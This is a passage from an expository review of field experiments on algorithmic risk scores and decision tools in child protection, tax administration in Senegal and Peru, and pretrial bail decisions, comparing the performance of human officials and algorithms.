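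*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a more direct effect in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For some referrals, supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, while little changed for children at lower risk. The agency also received fewer later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

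The score helped in Northampton by directing attention to high-risk children, but in Colorado it helped without doing so. The most likely explanation is that the officials were making different decisions. In Colorado, they were choosing whether to visit a family, and a visit is most useful when there is something new to discover. A long history of reports does little to indicate whether there is. In Northampton, they were deciding how closely to supervise a case and how much help or protection to give. A long history is more relevant to those decisions because it may show that earlier, milder measures did not work.

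The number of people involved may matter too. A team of five that discusses every report can use a score to start the discussion, while a supervisor responsible for many cases may need it to decide which files to open first. Both explanations are plausible, but the trials took place in different counties with different staff, and neither trial was designed to test them.

The trials also measured success differently. Baron and colleagues counted later reports of maltreatment. In Colorado, access to the score had no significant effect on these reports, which Grimon and Mills consider an unreliable measure because they depend on who happens to see the child. In Northampton, some of the fall in reports could have come from the foster-care placements themselves, since children who had left home were no longer in the care of the parents who had been reported. Removing a child unnecessarily is also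 a serious harm. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that all the extra placements were justified.

### Where the score changed little

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the third trial, which used a similar score, in Douglas County, Colorado. According to Grimon and Mills, teams with the score spent slightly less time on each discussion and changed some of their decisions about whom to investigate. But the pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes.

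The method of random assignment made this harder. The county decided by team and day who would see scores, so a family could fall into either group each time someone reported it. If the chance was one half each time, seven in eight families with three reports would have had a team see their score at least once. The comparison group would then include many families the score had already affected. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by assigning each household once.

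The Douglas County result is best read as leaving open whether the score helped children, but it raises doubts about how much the score influenced decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some with scores and some without, and found only two decisions that a high score had changed.

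*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found small but real effects in a natural experiment in a large western county. For technical reasons, the county's computer system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. The score did not change how they treated higher-risk reports.

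The effects also faded after the first few months. Staff may have lost interest in the score, in which case the benefit disappeared. Or they may have learned from the morning meetings what a low-risk family looks like and applied this in the afternoon, which would spread the benefit and make the two sessions more alike. Either way, an agency that evaluates a score only in its first months may misjudge its lasting effect.

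### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the best-known of these tools, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Like the Colorado tool, it uses scores from 1 to 20, but it puts more pressure on staff. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal is 18 or above, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can decide otherwise. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, report that supervisors still chose not to investigate 21 percent of the children to whom the default applied.

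For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Certain database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures, so a parent with several past reports could appear to have none. This created an unplanned test of automation bias. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones as readily as the right ones.

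After the launch, decisions generally moved closer to the scores, but staff were less likely to follow a score that the fault had distorted. When the score understated a child's risk, they still tended to investigate. They could do this because they also saw the family's records and the caller's account. But when a supervisor had to approve a decision not to investigate, Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency to go along with scores that were too high. Making it harder to disagree seems to have made staff slightly worse at catching errors.

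This is encouraging evidence that experienced officials can notice a faulty score. But many of the errors were mild, and staff who notice that a family's history is missing might not notice a subtler flaw in how an algorithm weighs that history. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the algorithm should have produced. The study shows that staff resisted the faulty scores, but not that their decisions made children safer.

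### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, so researchers can study race there with far more confidence than in Colorado. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the tool with an algorithm-only policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They also calculated the rates from before staff had the tool.

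| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 points |
| Staff with the algorithm, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |

With staff involved, the gap was less than half what it would have been under the algorithm alone. The cut-off of 15 produces one of the largest gaps, but staff involvement also narrowed the gap at every other cut-off from 10 upwards. The county never intended to let the algorithm decide by itself, so this comparison shows what human discretion prevented rather than what the tool improved.

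Measuring the effect of the tool itself requires a comparison with staff decisions before it was introduced. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, analysed reports from 2010 to 2020. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11, and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half. They checked the removals result against a comparison group of reports that staff had to investigate by law, whatever the score. Two of the three authors lead the research programme behind these tools, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

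Fogliato and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in disparities after the launch. The two results may be compatible, since a change of two or three points is easy to miss over a shorter period.

The gap can shrink even when investigations of Black families increase. In the figures from Cheng and colleagues, the rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for Black children and 11.6 for white children, so the difference between them shrank. Other changes in the county may have contributed, but the default for high scores would also tend to narrow the gap. Before the tool, staff investigated reports about Black children at a rate 6 points higher than reports about white children with the same score. The default could therefore add investigations for a larger share of high-scoring white children. Consistent with this, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap shrank mostly among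 high-risk reports.

This is an improvement if investigations protect children, because the county had been overlooking some white children and the tool helped correct that. Rittenhouse and colleagues support this view with evidence that missed cases and needless investigations fell for both races, though they used later removals to classify the cases. Someone who thinks most investigations are harmful would say the county made its treatment of families more equal by intruding on more of them.

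### Whether foster care is the right thing to predict

But removal to foster care measures what an agency did, which may differ from what happened to the child. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in Michigan which found that a call about a Black child was 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child in the same danger of future maltreatment. With that disparity, an agency that removes 10 of every 100 white children at a certain level of danger would remove 15 or 16 of every 100 Black children at the same level. An algorithm that learns from those removals will tend to give the Black children higher scores. Leaving race out of the inputs will not prevent this if other inputs, such as a family's past contact with the agency, are linked to race.

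The first version of Allegheny County's tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped this target. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the county's human services department, says it did so because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. Anyone can report a family, including a hostile neighbour or a former partner, whereas a removal requires a court to find a serious danger. Removal may therefore be a better measure of harm than the alternatives in an agency's own files, even if it is biased.

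Hospital records are stronger evidence that the score reflects real danger. In Colorado, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, within each of the main racial, ethnic and income groups. But a score can rank children correctly within each group and still overstate the risk for one group as a whole. Hospital diagnoses can also be biased, since some studies suggest that doctors are more likely to suspect abuse when a child is Black. This problem affects injury counts less than diagnoses of maltreatment.

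Whether people and the algorithm appear to do better together also depends on which outcome is used as the target. Cheng and colleagues found that the Allegheny algorithm predicted removals and new reports better than staff did. By that standard there was no complementarity, and every override was suspect. But staff said they were trying to judge something else, particularly whether the child was safe now. In Colorado, where researchers used hospital records, the same kind of disagreement with the score looked like good judgment.

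This problem is worse when agencies evaluate themselves. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the official evaluation for Allegheny County, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action afterwards. On that measure, accuracy rose for children whom staff investigated and may have fallen slightly for those they did not. But the agency's employees decide whether to take further action, so the measure partly shows whether one group of staff agreed with another.

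Less visible choices, which developers may think of as technical, also help determine which families receive a visit. The first version of the Allegheny tool calculated two scores for every child in a report and showed staff only the highest. A family with four children therefore had eight chances of producing a high score, while a family with one child had two. *The Devil is in the Details*, a critical audit of the tool published by the American Civil Liberties Union, examines the values built into such choices.

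### Which features researchers have tested

The tools look alike, with scores from 1 to 20 and a person making the final decision, but the counties used them differently.

| County | When staff see the score | Effect of a high score | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Colorado county | After hearing the allegation, before discussing it | None required | Random assignment by household |
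| Northampton | Alongside the case records | Supervisor decides | Random assignment |
| Douglas | After an initial discussion | None required | Random assignment by team and day |
| Allegheny | After the screener's own assessment | Investigation by default at the top scores | Comparisons over time |

In the two successful trials, officials received the score together with other information about the case and could disagree with the score. The trials tested only whether having the score was better than not having it. No group of officials had to follow the score, so the trials did not test the effect of being free to disagree.

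Grimon and Mills suggest that two other features helped in Colorado. The algorithm used only past records, which gave the team the clear role of assessing the allegation, and people made the decision as a group. Neither idea has been properly tested. Larger teams did seem to produce somewhat more equal results with the score, but the researchers had not assigned team sizes at random and could not detect a difference in overall harm. Group discussion may not be essential, since supervisors in Northampton used a score successfully in a different arrangement.

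The clearest difference between the tools is Allegheny County's default. It may account for much of the fall in racial disparities, but it also applies to the cases where staff were slightly worse at rejecting wrong scores. The estimates from Colorado suggest that a default would add little where teams already use the score well. A county could test the default's effect by applying it to a random half of its high-scoring reports.

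Timing may be just as important, and it would be easier to test. In Douglas County, teams looked at the score after they had largely made up their minds, and they mostly explained away any disagreement with it. In the larger Colorado trial, teams saw the score before their discussion, when it could still affect which questions they asked. The difference in timing could explain why similar scores had such different effects in the same state, but nobody has yet randomly assigned some teams to see the score before they talk and others afterwards.

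## Tax and regulatory offices in Senegal and Peru

In the child protection trials, a person always made the decision, so researchers could only estimate how the algorithm would have done alone. Agencies in Senegal and Peru, by contrast, have let algorithms value property, assign cases to legal analysts and choose which firms to audit. In each of three field experiments, officials did the same task for a comparison group. Officials did better at choosing firms and assigning cases, but algorithms did far better at valuing property.

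### Choosing firms to audit in Senegal

A tax office can audit only a fraction of firms each year. In *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the registration of their trial, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) write that inspectors' private information could be valuable in a country with a weak tax system, but that relying on it "opens the door to discrimination".

Inspectors chose half of the tax audits in Senegal's annual programme, and the other half were selected using a transparent risk formula. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audits selected by formula were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors and found 47 percent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

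Earlier versions of the study gave very different figures from the latest estimate of 47 percent. An April 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer reported that the two kinds of audit found similar amounts of evasion, and that the formula's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. In 2025, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89 percent, which means the formula's choices uncovered 11 francs of evasion for every 100 that the inspectors' choices uncovered. The current abstract and Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, put the shortfall at 47 percent, or 53 francs for every 100.

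In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a review for the World Bank, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced every main result in January 2026. Neither their review nor the revised abstract explains why the figure changed. Their check confirms that the code produces the published numbers, but it doesn't show that the newer way of calculating the shortfall is better. The gap in audits carried out is a firmer finding because it moved only from 18 points to 17.

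That gap also means the experiment did not test the formula by itself, because officials still had to carry out the audits it chose. Suppose they complete 60 of every 100 audits on the inspectors' list and 43 of every 100 on the formula's. Even if each completed audit finds the same amount of evasion, the formula's list will uncover 28 percent less. An inspector might skip a firm on the formula's list because she knows it has closed, which would be a good use of private information, or she might put less effort into cases she did not choose.

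According to Brockmeyer's abstract, the firms' recorded characteristics cannot explain the gap. Simple hostility to algorithms also seems an unlikely cause, since 80 percent of inspectors said they favoured using data to select audits. The IGC, a development research organisation, describes implementation as the main bottleneck and adds that firms rated the formula's audits less positively.

*How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found equal rates of evasion among the firms chosen by inspectors and those chosen by the formula. But the inspectors had chosen larger firms, where the same rate of evasion is worth more money.

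### Valuing property in Dakar

Senegal taxes property on its annual rental value, but Dakar has few reliable records of rents or sales. Between June 2021 and April 2023, the tax administration sent 268 temporary employees, each with four days' training, to carry out the city's first digital property census. For *Discretion versus Algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, containing over 41,600 properties, into two groups of 47.

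In the first group, employees asked occupants about the rent, or used their own judgment if nobody could give a believable figure. In the second, they recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of cladding and the state of the fence. An algorithm combined these entries with measurements from satellite images to estimate the value. The employees supplied only data, not opinions, and did not see the estimate. The researchers also applied a simpler algorithm to these properties, without input from the employees.

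Both algorithms used a formula of this kind:

log of value = constant + effect of built area + effect of floors + effects of recorded features + effect of neighbourhood

The simpler version leaves out the recorded features. Licensed assessors valued 4,916 properties across the study area and the neighbourhoods outside the census to provide data for fitting the formulas. The government would ideally use these experts everywhere, but their daily fee is ten times what it pays the temporary employees. Knebelmann and colleagues then compared the three methods on 2,289 properties in the census with an expert value.

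Employees' valuations of annual rent differed from the expert value by about 8.5 million CFA francs on average, or roughly $15,000. The algorithm combined with their input was off by 4.7 million francs, 45 percent less, and the algorithm alone by 3.7 million, 56 percent less.

The experts' valuations were used both to train the algorithms and to measure their accuracy, which could have favored the algorithms. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only properties left out of the training, and the results barely changed. They also trained algorithms on rents and values reported by owners and tenants. These versions were still more accurate than the employees, but less clearly so, and they spread the tax between cheap and expensive properties no better than the employees did. Much of the algorithms' success therefore depended on being trained on good valuations.

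### How wrong entries spoiled the mixture

The mixture should have been more accurate than the simpler algorithm because it used more information. In tests with features recorded by the experts, its average error was 30.6 percent of a property's value, compared with 34.8 percent for the simpler algorithm. But in the census, temporary employees recorded the features and made mistakes. They had the most trouble with the type of cladding, probably because the form offered six types that take some technical knowledge to tell apart.

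These mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra information. In the field, the mixture's average error was about 1 million francs larger than the simpler algorithm's. When Knebelmann and colleagues replaced the employees' entries with the experts', the mixture's average error fell by 1.9 million francs, which would have made the mixture more accurate than the simpler algorithm. The division of work was reasonable, but the employees lacked the skill for their part.

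After the census, the researchers also tested another way of combining employees and algorithms, by adding employees' own valuations and each property's rental status to the simpler algorithm. This raised the share of estimates within 30 percent of the expert value from 58 to 63 percent. The employees therefore provided information that the algorithm lacked, but the gain was small relative to the cost of sending someone to every property. Nobody in Dakar tested the advice design.

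### Tax bills for cheap and expensive properties

For a property tax, horizontal equity requires similar bills for similar properties, and vertical equity requires higher bills for more expensive ones. The table gives the median tax due as a share of the expert value. Under the tax code, this share should rise with value because owners who live in their property get a discount. The last column gives horizontal inequity, measured as the average distance of tax rates from the median rate, as a percentage of that median.

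| Method | Cheapest fifth | Most expensive fifth | Spread of tax rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax code, using expert values | 4.4% | 8.6% | |
| Employees alone | 3.8% | 1.7% | 143% |
| Algorithm with employees' entries | 6.7% | 5.2% | 60% |
| Algorithm alone | 5.4% | 6.6% | 46% |

Under the employees' valuations, owners of the most expensive properties faced less than half the tax rate of owners of the cheapest. Differences between employees accounted for 34 percent of the variation in errors, compared with 9 percent when employees only recorded features. The mixture also taxed cheap properties at a higher rate than expensive ones. Only the algorithm on its own taxed expensive properties at a higher rate, and it still undertaxed the most expensive fifth.

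The evidence points to ignorance, rather than bribery, as the reason employees undervalued expensive properties. When the researchers showed them a photograph of an expensive property, where no owner could reward them, their average estimate was 31 percent of its true value. In the census, they undervalued expensive properties whether or not they had met the owner. Neither a fact sheet on Dakar property values nor experience in the field made their estimates more accurate.

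Employees valued cheap properties more accurately than the simpler algorithm did. In the cheapest fifth, their median valuation was 83 percent of the expert value, while the algorithm's was 124 percent. Employees could get useful information by talking to an owner or finding out what a tenant paid. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest leaving this fifth to employees if the government particularly wants to avoid overtaxing the owners of cheap properties.

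This choice depends on which error is judged worse, because the algorithm was still closer to the expert values overall, even for cheap properties. It would also bring back some arbitrary differences between bills. Employees valued the property in the same photograph about 31 percent lower when the researchers told them its owner was retired, although retired owners in Dakar do not have lower incomes or cheaper properties.

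Leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to employees would be a form of case splitting, so the office would have to identify these properties before valuing them. The algorithm would miss 17 percent of them, and the owners of those missed would still tend to be overcharged. The split would also cost more than using the algorithm alone. Knebelmann and colleagues estimate that each franc spent would produce 463 francs of tax bills, compared with 798 for the algorithm alone and 133 for employees alone. They calculated these results afterwards and did not test the split in the field.

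### Whether owners accepted the algorithm

In a survey of about 4,000 property owners, half preferred the algorithm for the region, and 44.5 percent preferred it for their own property. The second figure was 37 percent among owners of the cheapest fifth of properties and 58 percent among owners of the most expensive fifth, even though accurate valuations would hurt the second group most. Owners' preferences were most closely linked to which method they thought would give them the lowest bill. Owners of the most expensive properties may not have realised how much money the employees' mistakes were saving them.

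Knebelmann and colleagues also showed owners an imaginary tax bill, randomly varying the amount and whether an algorithm or an employee had set it. Halving the bill raised the share willing to pay by 10.2 percentage points, while who or what had set it made no significant difference. After the researchers told owners that the algorithm gave similar properties similar bills, willingness to pay was 2.9 points higher for the algorithm's bills, a borderline result. They did not tell owners that the algorithm tended to overvalue cheap properties, and that information might have had the opposite effect.

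Owners' responses to real bills provide a better test. In the algorithm neighbourhoods, the tax administration based bills on the simpler algorithm's values. Overall, about 4 percent of properties were involved in visits to the tax office, complaints or appeals. These were 1.3 percentage points more common in the algorithm neighbourhoods, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the size of the bill. Owners seem to have objected to paying more rather than to the algorithm.

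The total amount billed was 68 percent higher with the algorithm's more accurate valuations, but total payments were only 15 percent higher. Most owners paid nothing, whichever method set their bill.

### Assigning cases in Peru

At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, managers normally assign legal analysts cases against firms that may have broken environmental rules. In 2023, with a large backlog and dozens of temporary analysts arriving, OEFA tried an algorithm that assigned cases to fit each analyst's available time. The algorithm accounted for deadlines, the complexity of each case and the expected time for each stage, and was meant to even out workloads.

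In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned 56 analysts to receive the algorithm's lists and 39 to receive cases from managers. The algorithm first made lists for every analyst so that the two groups' cases would be similar. OEFA then erased the second group's lists and asked managers to share out those cases as they saw fit. The study covered 1,405 cases.

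By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1 percent of the cases assigned by managers and 37.8 percent of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm lowered the completion rate by 5 percentage points. The evidence is fairly weak, because a test that reshuffled analysts between the groups gave a p-value of 0.07 and the effect was not statistically significant without the adjustments.

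The likely reason is that managers knew their staff. They tended to give complex cases to more experienced analysts, which the algorithm hardly did. The algorithm could have had little data on 34 of the analysts, because OEFA hired them after running it.

Suppose, for example, that two analysts have 40 days to finish two complex cases and four simple ones. Each needs 10 days for a simple case, but the experienced analyst needs 20 days for a complex case and the newcomer needs 40. If a manager gives both complex cases to the experienced analyst and the simple ones to the newcomer, they finish all six. If each receives one complex case and two simple ones, which looks fairer, they finish five, because the newcomer has time for only the two simple cases.

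The data fit this explanation, though not conclusively. In one analysis, nearly all the lost productivity came from complex cases, but in another the effect did not differ significantly by complexity. Managers also had fewer analysts to consider than usual, so they may have matched cases to analysts more carefully than they could across the whole office. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no change in fines or appeals, but they could observe these only for cases that had progressed far enough.

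The algorithm also suggested completion dates, and the researchers randomly chose which cases would display them. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, again a borderline result. The estimated gain was about 5 points for cases that managers had assigned and almost zero for cases the algorithm had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that dates work better alongside managers' judgment, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between the two groups.

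If the result holds up, a manager who chooses the analyst and an algorithm that proposes the timetable do better together than either method of assignment without dates. This division of labor fits the centaur model. But analysts may have worked on the dated cases first and left others until later. When managers assigned the cases, analysts with more dated cases did finish more work overall, but the managers may have picked people who were likely to finish anyway.

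### Why Senegal's two experiments disagree

The same national tax administration took part in both Senegalese experiments, and Sarr, who works at the finance ministry, co-wrote both studies. Senegal's skill at using algorithms therefore cannot alone explain the opposite results. The two experiments involved different tasks, people and algorithms.

| | Audit selection | Property valuation |
|---|---|---|
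| Who made the human choices | Highly skilled tax inspectors | Temporary employees with four days' training |
| What the algorithm learned from | No known cases of evasion; the formula followed international practice | 4,916 expert valuations |
| What the office wanted to know | How much a firm was hiding | What a visible building would rent for |
| What happened next | Officials had to carry out an audit | The value went onto a tax bill |

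Knebelmann and colleagues emphasise that the inspectors were skilled and that the audit formula could not learn from known evasion. Private information probably mattered too. An inspector may have heard that a firm keeps two sets of accounts, but most of what determines a rent in Dakar is visible from the street or from space. Location, built area and number of floors alone accounted for 86 percent of the variation in log property values.

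The audit formula's lack of training is probably not the whole explanation. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. A better algorithm could not have found evasion that left no trace in the records, and officials would still have had to carry out its audits. The two experiments differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

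### What another office could check

An office could learn a lot about its staff and its algorithm by obtaining reliable answers for a few hundred randomly chosen cases and having each assess them separately. In Dakar, a test with only two photographs showed that employees did not recognise expensive property. For audits, the office would have to investigate some firms at random, since nobody knows how much an unaudited firm is hiding. Black and colleagues used American tax audits that were selected at random.

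If staff do worse than the algorithm overall, the office should look for types of case where they do better, as with cheap properties in Dakar, and check that it can recognise those cases beforehand. The Peruvian case suggests also checking whether managers consistently match work to people in a way that the algorithm's data cannot reproduce. An office could look at who currently handles its hardest cases before replacing the managers who assign them.

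When staff supply the algorithm's data, an expert should redo some of their entries to check them. If the entries are poor, the office can train staff, simplify the form or drop the affected features. When staff have to act on the algorithm's choices, the office should count how many they carry out and ask why they didn't carry out the rest. A low rate may mean that the algorithm is choosing badly or that staff are neglecting good choices.

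These checks should work in richer countries, but the effects may differ in size. The algorithm in Dakar replaced guesses by people who had almost no records to consult. An assessor with a database of recent sales would probably make smaller mistakes, leaving less for an algorithm to correct. But the algorithm would also have better data, so it is hard to predict which would improve more. Many tax offices in the United States and Canada already value property by formula, so a useful experiment there would test when a person should correct the formula's estimate.

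Better records may make audit algorithms more useful, because they can reveal evasion that a simple formula would miss. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) used data on every income tax return in Pakistan to develop a method that estimates, for each taxpayer, how much money an audit would recover, how it would affect later tax payments and what it would cost. These estimates are closer to what a tax office wants to know than a general risk score is.

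The IGC describes work in an Indian state where machine learning accurately identified "ghost firms", but this did not necessarily make enforcement more successful. The models had learned from indirect signs of fraud, which did not always match violations that officials could legally act on.

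## Judges with risk scores

Courts cannot release defendants at random to see which of them commit crimes, so researchers have looked for other ways to compare judges with algorithms. Many have studied bail, because judges decide it within minutes and the law often gives them a narrow aim. In one American city, most judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. In a Wisconsin county, the judge did better than the algorithm, and its advice made no measurable difference. In Kentucky, a recommendation changed judges' decisions substantially even though it gave them almost no new information.

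### Outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. The judge may accept a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require bail money, or order detention. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail, which can affect whether a court later convicts them. The usual aim is to release as many people as possible while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new crimes. Researchers usually measure new crimes by new arrests.

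Researchers can observe misconduct before trial only among people whom a judge released. Because of this selective labels problem, they cannot compare a judge with an algorithm simply by counting errors. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, but only 65 of them are the same. If 8 of those 65 misbehaved, the algorithm's total could be anything from 8 to 23, because the judge jailed the other 15.

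Those 15 might not have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have detained them based on private information, such as a threat to a witness. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) reports the same problem with small loans. Repayment records showed whether an officer was right to approve a loan that an algorithm would have refused, but there were no repayment records for loans that the officer had refused and the algorithm would have approved.

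### The simulation that raised hopes

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly overcame this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. The courts in their data assigned cases at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. The lenient judges released some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and the data showed how those people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved if released.

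They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or detention by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. The results attracted attention because releasing more people normally leads to more misconduct, and a better ranking of defendants seemed to allow a large reduction in either detention or crime without increasing the other.

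Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judges' errors. The judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges detained more people from across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest. Judges also put too much weight on the current charge. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests much of their error was inconsistency.

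This compared judges alone with an algorithm alone. Courts that bought risk scores kept their judges, so achieving the simulated gains depended on how judges responded to the scores. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's where they made such mistakes was an improvement, but whether replacing all their decisions would be an improvement depended on how one weighed release against crime.

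### Sixty-two judges in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and an algorithm's recommendation. The judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations. They released 54 percent of the people the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

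A judge might override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, which does not make her worse at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the court had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores

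If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the judge's decisions are compared with releasing the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. The judge's failure rate can be calculated from court records, but the algorithm's is only partly known because some defendants it would have released were detained. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

To estimate the missing part, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges largely by chance. They took everyone below a given risk score and, for each judge, plotted the misconduct rate against the share of these defendants the judge had released. Some judges had released nearly all of them. The researchers extended the line through these points to 100 percent to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the whole group. They repeated this for a series of scores.

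They estimated that 13.8 percent of the people the algorithm recommended for release would have misbehaved if all of them had been released. The estimate for all defendants was 14.7 percent. Among the people judges actually released, the rate was 15.9 percent, which is higher than if the judges had released everyone.

Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of those they detained would have misbehaved. But if the true rate for all defendants were one percentage point higher, which is well within the margin of error, the rate for detained defendants would be about 15 percent, close to the rate among those released. Even then, the judges would have done little to separate risky defendants from safe ones.

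Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random. The margin of error on the 90 percent figure is about 12 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or as high as a fifth.

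The differences between judges were partly systematic. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, her rate in the second half was on average 0.69 points above it. A more sophisticated algorithm, built with Kleinberg and colleagues' method, reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 points and raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to 95 percent.

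The researchers calculate that automating the decisions at existing release rates would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year, saving $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would instead free about 1,950 more people a year, a gain worth $58 million in earnings and government benefits. It would lower the misconduct rate among released people but raise the number of incidents from roughly 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

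### What the better judges did differently

Experience, gender, race and political party did not predict which judges did well, and neither did how often they overrode the algorithm. The only clear predictor was a background in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, so the difference probably came from how they used other information.

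The weaker judges were harsher than the better ones on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They paid less attention to warnings from court staff, such as one about a threat to a victim, which predicted it better. They also set money bail more often, without reliable information about what defendants could afford. The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

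Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges' release decisions changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendants, but the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not change significantly. In terms of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model, the better judges were picking out private information and the weaker judges were responding to noise.

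The explanation is less certain than the finding that most judges did badly. The researchers compared two groups, counting as "high-skill" any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. That group could therefore include judges who were probably worse than the algorithm. On average, though, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above.

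These judges also had little chance to learn anything in person. They generally decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant, who then appeared by video for less than five minutes. The results may not apply to a court where the judge questions defendants and hears from their lawyers.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Angelova and colleagues had no comparison group of judges without advice, so they could not tell whether the algorithm had helped. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation and the risk score it was based on, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets defendants go without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases in *Does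 AI help humans make better decisions?*

The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint show how often the judge and the algorithm agreed:

| | Judge without the advice | Judge with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the algorithm favoured cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge favoured cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

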